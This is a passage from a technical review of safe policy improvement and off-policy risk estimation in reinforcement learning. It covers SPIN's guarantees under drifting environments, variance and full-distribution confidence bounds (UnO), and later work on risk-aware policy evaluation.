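| SPIN: gain | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Assumes stationarity: gain | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| No safety test: gain | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

When the environment didn't change, the method that assumed stationarity was right to do so, and it gained more than SPIN. When the environment did change, SPIN was safer and performed better. The safety test reduced performance little, if at all. At speeds 1 and 2, SPIN gained more than the version without the test, even though that version could use all the data to search for a new policy.

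SPIN exceeded the 5% limit at speeds 2 and 3. Chandak and colleagues fairly describe its failure rate as near the target, but an excess that persists over 10,000 trials is hard to attribute to chance. The exact split of the data mattered less. Holding back only a quarter of the data for testing lowered violations to between 3.6% and 5.4% when the environment was changing, but it also reduced the gains, because less test data means wider intervals and fewer switches.

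For diabetes, the two algorithms made about the same gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. The algorithm that assumes stationarity sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but lost that advantage by deploying others that were worse than the original prescription.

The algorithm that assumes stationarity had no safety violations when the environment stayed the same, but it failed most often at speed 1, the slowest drift. Chandak and colleagues explain this by the width of its confidence intervals. Fast change makes past performance vary widely, so the intervals are wide, few candidate policies pass the test, and the safe policy stays in place. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow but are centered on an out-of-date average, so the algorithm can replace the safe policy with a worse one.

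### How far the guarantee reaches

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), one reviewer doubted that performance changes smoothly enough in many real problems. The reviewer also asked what happens if the artificial records are misleading and how much data SPIN needs before it is safe to use. Chandak and colleagues suggest checking the smoothness assumption with standard goodness-of-fit tests before relying on the method. They also argued that a rough trend is likely to be better than the horizontal line that other methods fit. Both answers are reasonable, although a good fit to past data can't rule out a sudden change next month. They conceded that there is no exact answer to how much data SPIN needs. The coverage guarantee is proven only as the amount of data grows without bound, so the 5% is approximate for any finite record.

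Reusing test data weakens the guarantee further. Ideally, each safety test would use data that no earlier test had used, but SPIN keeps adding to the same test set because fresh data alone would give very wide intervals. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and argue from the simulations that it can be negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity, but a medical device should meet a stricter standard than that.

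Even with fresh data, α would limit the risk of a bad switch at each decision, but not over the life of the system. Twenty independent tests that each had a 5% chance of a bad switch would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The confidence sequences in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* solve this problem for a policy whose value is constant, because all the intervals hold at once with probability 1 − α. SPIN has no equivalent for a policy whose value changes. Its failure rate is also measured over all decisions, and keeping the safe policy always counts as a success. If SPIN switched half the time, one switch in ten could therefore be for the worse without exceeding a 5% limit.

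Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN may not be safe when performance changes abruptly, as it does when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that carry over from one episode to the next, and they suggest time-series models that allow for such errors as future work. The change must be passive, so SPIN can't account for wear that the candidate policy would cause. If nobody recorded the behavior policy's action probabilities, estimating them can bias the results and raise the failure rate. All the evidence comes from simulations, whose regular cycles again suit the fitted curves.

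### Safe policy improvement since SPIN

Much of the later work on safe policy improvement deals with scarce data rather than drift. According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), most methods that guarantee an improvement rely on discrete environments. One of the most common, SPIBB, follows the behavior policy wherever there is too little data about an action. This doesn't protect against data that is plentiful but out of date. *SNPL* (2025) addresses the problem that SPIN solves by splitting its data. It adds random noise to the lower bounds while narrowing down the candidates, then corrects the final bounds for that selection. If no policy passes, it returns the baseline, as SPIN does.

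SPIN either deploys a candidate policy or rejects it. Prinster and colleagues allow an intermediate option by limiting how much more likely the new policy can be to take any action than the safe policy is. Their method assumes stationarity.

Abrupt change, which SPIN excludes, has had more attention recently. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, consider sensors whose readings are off by an unknown amount that stays fixed within an episode but can jump between episodes. They forecast the offset from its history and correct the forecast using what happens when the agent moves. For example, a robot that travels three steps north and hits a wall must have started three steps south of one. This lets an existing policy work with faulty readings, but it doesn't test whether a new policy is safe to deploy. The extension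 in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* covers a study that moves from one hospital to another halfway through, and reweights the earlier data by the patients' ages. This works only if the relevant difference is observed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) also focuses on abrupt, substantial changes, but its safety constraints are soft, so an agent may sometimes violate them.

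Other researchers have applied the safety check to each action rather than to the choice of policy. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that forecasts conditions such as traffic density and tightens limits, such as the following distance, before conditions worsen. If the policy proposes an action outside the limits, the system substitutes one inside them. In a simulated highway merge, this produced fewer safety violations than fixed constraints did, with competitive reward. But the system read current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do, and its safety properties depend on accurate forecasts and on some safe action being available.

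Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, treats a future situation as unsafe if the environment will reach it faster than the agent can adapt. SPIN does not check for this, and falls back on the safe policy even if that policy is getting much worse as conditions change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shares SPIN's assumption that conditions change only between episodes, and forecasts an agent's clearance from obstacles at least ten steps ahead. Its guarantee, too, holds with high probability only if the forecasts are well calibrated.

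## Bounding the variance and the whole distribution of outcomes

SPIN compares average returns, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the safe policy earns 10 every day, while a candidate earns 11 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 80 on the other. The candidate averages 10.09, so it is better by SPIN's standard, but a doctor might well disagree because of the rare large loss. In two papers from 2021, Chandak and his co-authors put confidence bounds on the variance of a policy's returns and then on their whole distribution, again using only data from another policy.

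### Estimating the variance of an untried policy

The variance is the average squared distance between a return and the mean. It is 0 for the safe policy above and about 82 for the candidate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) first shows that the usual reweighting gives the wrong variance. In the earlier ten-episode example, the new policy picks A (reward 1) and B (reward 2) equally often, so its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25. The reweighted returns are 0.625 for each of the eight A's and 5 for each of the two B's. Their average is correctly 1.5, but their sample variance is about 3.4 and would settle near 3.06 with unlimited data. Multiplying by ρ once converts β's probabilities into the new policy's. Computing the variance squares the reweighted returns, and therefore ρ, so the result mostly reflects how uneven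 the weights are.

The remedy uses another formula for the variance, the average squared return minus the square of the average return:

σ² = E[ρG²] − (E[ρG])²

E is the average over episodes collected under β. The first term is ordinary importance sampling with G² in place of G, and in the example it equals (8 × 0.625 × 1 + 2 × 2.5 × 4)/10 = 2.5. Squaring the estimated mean for the second term would reintroduce ρ², so Chandak and colleagues split the episodes into two halves, estimate the mean in each and multiply the two estimates. The halves are independent, so the product is correct on average.

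If each half holds one B, the estimate is 2.5 − 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which is the true variance. If both B's fall in one half, the two means are 2.375 and 0.625, and the estimate is about 1.02. If the data has three B's, two of them in one half, the estimate is −0.125, although a variance can't be negative. The estimator is unbiased, but its estimate from a single dataset can be far off, and rounding negative estimates up to zero would bias it.

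A simpler estimator, which weights each squared distance from the estimated mean by ρ, is biased but converges to the true variance. In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, it showed almost no bias on two of three tasks, and on the third, diabetes treatment, the bias appeared only when data were scarce.

### Turning two means into a bound on the variance

Both terms in the formula come from means, so any method for bounding a mean can bound the variance. Suppose the average squared return lies between 2.3 and 2.7 and the average return between 1.4 and 1.6. The square of the average return then lies between 1.96 and 2.56. The variance is at most 2.7 − 1.96 = 0.74. The lower bound is 2.3 − 2.56 = −0.26, which is raised to 0 because a variance can't be negative. The bounds on the two means share α between them, as in SPIN's safety test.

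Modest uncertainty about the means leads to large uncertainty about the variance. In this small example, the range of the rewards is more informative than the data, because returns between 1 and 2 can't have a variance above 0.25. Chandak and colleagues trim their intervals to such limits.

Longer episodes cause a worse problem. If β gives every action a probability just above 0.1, the importance ratio of a ten-step episode can approach 10 billion. Even when all returns lie between 0 and 1, the reweighted returns can range from 0 to nearly 10 billion. Standard inequalities give confidence intervals whose width depends directly on this range. With a million episodes, a 95% interval from one such inequality, Hoeffding's, would extend about 14 million on either side of the estimate, even though the true average can't exceed 1.

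Thomas and two colleagues had solved this problem for lower bounds in 2015. They replaced every reweighted return above a threshold, say 100, with the threshold. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. In the example, Hoeffding's margin shrinks from 14 million to 0.14. But an upper bound on the truncated average could fall below the true average, so truncation alone doesn't give valid upper bounds.

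To get upper bounds, Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible return from each return before reweighting. Every value is then zero or negative, so the extreme values are very low. Truncating them can only raise the average, so an upper bound stays valid. They then add the largest possible return back, which works because importance ratios average 1. In the ten-episode data, subtracting 2 turns each A into 0.625 × (1 − 2) = −0.625 and each B into 0. The average is −0.5, and adding 2 gives 1.5 again.

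For independent episodes, these intervals have guaranteed coverage at any sample size, but they are wide. The alternative is an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples whole episodes with replacement. Its intervals were narrower in 100 trials on each of three simulated tasks. Like SPIN's intervals, however, they can fail more often than α when data are limited.

### One band for every statistic

Variance is a crude measure of danger. A policy that earned 9 on most days and 100 on one day in a hundred would have the same variance as the candidate that occasionally loses 80. Telling a windfall from a disaster requires the distribution itself, and Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate all of it. Their method, UnO (for "universal off-policy estimator"), reweights the CDF:

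F̂(ν) = (sum of ρ over episodes with return at most ν) / n

where n is the number of episodes. In the ten-episode data, F̂(1) = 8 × 0.625/10 = 0.5 and F̂(2) = 0.5 + 2 × 2.5/10 = 1, which is exactly the new policy's distribution. The mean, the variance and any quantile follow from this estimate. So does the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of days, CVaR is −80 for the dangerous candidate and 10 for the safe policy. The estimated CDF can exceed 1 (with three B's it reaches about 1.19), and dividing by the total weight instead of n prevents this but adds some bias.

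UnO first bounds the CDF at a few return values, called key points. At each one, the CDF is the mean of a reweighted zero-or-one variable, so the truncated intervals apply, each with its own share of α. Because a CDF never falls as the return rises, a lower limit at one key point also holds everywhere to its right, and an upper limit holds everywhere to its left. Together, these limits form a band that contains the entire true CDF with probability at least 1 − α.

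Suppose returns run from 0 to 10 and there are two key points. Between 10% and 30% of returns are at most 3, and between 50% and 80% are at most 6. The band then allows these values:

| Statistic | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Median | 3 | 6 |
| CVaR of the worst 20% | 0 | 4.5 |
| Variance | 0.6 | 20.4 |

The lowest mean comes from pushing as much probability toward low returns as the band permits, with 30% at 0, 50% just above 3 and 20% just above 6. The highest variance comes from pushing probability toward both ends. If the band contains the true CDF, the bounds on all statistics hold at once. The band can therefore bound twenty statistics with a total error probability of at most α, whereas twenty separate intervals would have to divide α among them.

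A band built from only two key points is very loose. In the experiments, Chandak and colleagues let the number of points grow with the logarithm of the number of episodes. They used 5% of the data to choose the points' positions and shares of α, and the rest to compute the band.

Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials on each of three tasks with an overall failure rate of 0.05. UnO's bounds on the mean were competitive with those of a method designed only for the mean. For the variance, UnO often needed a tenth of the data that the variance-specific bounds needed. The competing bounds each used a failure rate of α/4 so that all four statistics would be covered together, but with a standard inequality this raises the data requirement by a factor of only about 1.4, which can't account for a tenfold gap. Chandak and colleagues attribute the gap to the older method squaring its bound on the mean,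 which in effect squares ρ, while UnO uses ρ only once.

Bounds on the variance and CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median, because those two statistics depend on the tails of the distribution. Bootstrap intervals were again much tighter but lacked the guarantee, and they don't hold for all statistics at once.

### Allowing the distribution to change

So far the band describes the distribution behind the old data. Chandak and colleagues first extend it to a one-off shift, as when a treatment developed for one population is used in another. The user supplies ε, an upper limit on how much the shift can change the probability of a return at or below any given value. UnO lowers the bottom of the band by ε, raises the top by ε and trims both to stay between 0 and 1. The coverage guarantee still holds if the true change is no larger than ε.

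The old data can't be used to estimate ε, so its value has to come from knowledge of the problem. Even a small ε greatly weakens the bounds that matter for rare disasters. If ε is 0.05, the band must allow for 5% of patients moving to the worst possible outcome. The lower bound on the average of the worst 5% then drops to the lowest possible return, however much data the clinic has.

The second extension covers smooth drift and follows SPIN's approach. At each key point, every past episode contributes ρ if its return was at or below that point and 0 otherwise. UnO fits a curve to this series to forecast future values, and uses the wild bootstrap to put an interval around the forecast. Joining the intervals across key points gives a band for the future distribution, but its coverage is only approximate.

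UnO's smoothness assumption is stronger than SPIN's because it applies to the probability that the return is at or below each possible value, not only to the average return. For example, if a return with no randomness climbs steadily from 4 to 6, the probability that it is at most 5 drops from 1 to 0 between one episode and the next, even though the average follows a straight line.

The test used a recommender system whose users' interests changed at different speeds. A policy that chose at random collected 1,000 episodes, and UnO then bounded the distribution of returns for a policy that would be nearly optimal in episode 1,001. When interests stayed the same, both versions of the band roughly contained the true CDF, and the version that assumed stationarity was narrower. When interests drifted, the stationary version missed the true CDF, and it missed badly when the drift was fast. The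 wild bootstrap version was more accurate and widened as the drift sped up. The published plots show average bands over 30 trials rather than failure rates, so they don't establish that the wild bootstrap version fails only 5% of the time.

### Missing records and long episodes

Like SPIN, these methods need β's recorded action probabilities, which records of a doctor's past decisions lack. Estimating them from data removes UnO's guaranteed coverage, though approximate bounds remain possible if the new policy is given the same information as the old one. If the old decision-maker used information that is missing from the data, the estimates may be wrong even with unlimited data. Recorded probabilities solve this problem, so a lender whose old system took race into account can use them to evaluate a new system that doesn't.

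Recorded probabilities don't reduce the noise of long episodes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that no method's worst-case error in estimating the CDF can shrink faster than √(E[ρ²]/n). In the example with actions A and B, E[ρ²] is nearly 10³⁹ for 200 choices in a row. For CVaR, the worst-case error also grows in inverse proportion to the share of outcomes being averaged. For the worst 5%, that is a factor of 20, so estimating their average as precisely as the mean can take 400 times as much data.

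Real problems are often easier than the worst case, and Huang and colleagues take advantage of this by using a model of the environment. The model predicts the distribution of the remaining return at each step, so importance sampling only has to correct the model's errors. On two simulated tasks with 200 steps, one of them diabetes treatment, this "doubly robust" estimator had lower error than the importance sampling that UnO uses. With very little data, the model alone sometimes did even better. Unlike UnO, this approach assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

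### Later bounds on risk

Much of the later work deals with single decisions, where importance ratios don't multiply over time. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021), from about the same time as UnO, turns one bound on the error of the CDF into bounds on many risk measures. It covers only measures that change little when the CDF changes little, which excludes quantiles. The bands in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so an analyst can watch the data arrive and stop at any time.

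Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study a company that chooses which language model answers each request and wants evidence that, say, 95% of requests will stay within a cost budget. They find that the estimate is much more precise if it counts overruns rather than requests within budget. Suppose logged requests were assigned to five models at random and the policy being evaluated always uses one of them, so that ρ is either 0 or 5. If 5% of the policy's requests go over budget, the reweighted count of requests within budget has about 16 times the variance of the reweighted count of overruns. On RouterBench, a benchmark of 36,481 prompts, certifying a policy with 90% probability took 26,700 logged requests when counting those within budget and 1,900 when counting overruns.

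The difference changed which policy the company could deploy. With 3,640 logged requests, counting overruns certified a policy every time, and average answer quality was 0.607. Counting successes almost always left the default policy in place, with a quality of 0.305. A company that kept only summaries of the successes can still recover the better bound if it also stored the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. UnO counts returns at or below a key point, so it already counts the failures when disasters are low returns. It gives the worse bound when bad outcomes are at the top of the scale, as high costs are.

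UnO evaluates given policies, and Chandak and colleagues left using it to find better ones for future work. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) finds better policies for single decisions by choosing the one with the best lower confidence bound on CVaR or another risk measure. Where a policy would take an action that β never took, the method can assume the worst outcome, which favors policies that stay close to β. The guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy's actions well, and its error shrinks with more data at the same rate as when the goal is the average reward. β's action probabilities must still be known.

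For longer episodes, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the whole return distribution from as many samples as conventional methods need to estimate the mean alone. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) predicts the range in which a single future return will fall. When the data come from another policy, its coverage guarantee is only asymptotic, and errors in the estimated importance weights can reduce coverage.

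*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses repeated deployment, as SPIN does. It builds on the conformal method of Prinster and colleagues, which controls only the expected risk, and uses a bootstrap to keep each selected policy's risk below a threshold with high probability. The method doesn't require independent and identically distributed data, but its guarantee, like SPIN's, is only asymptotic.
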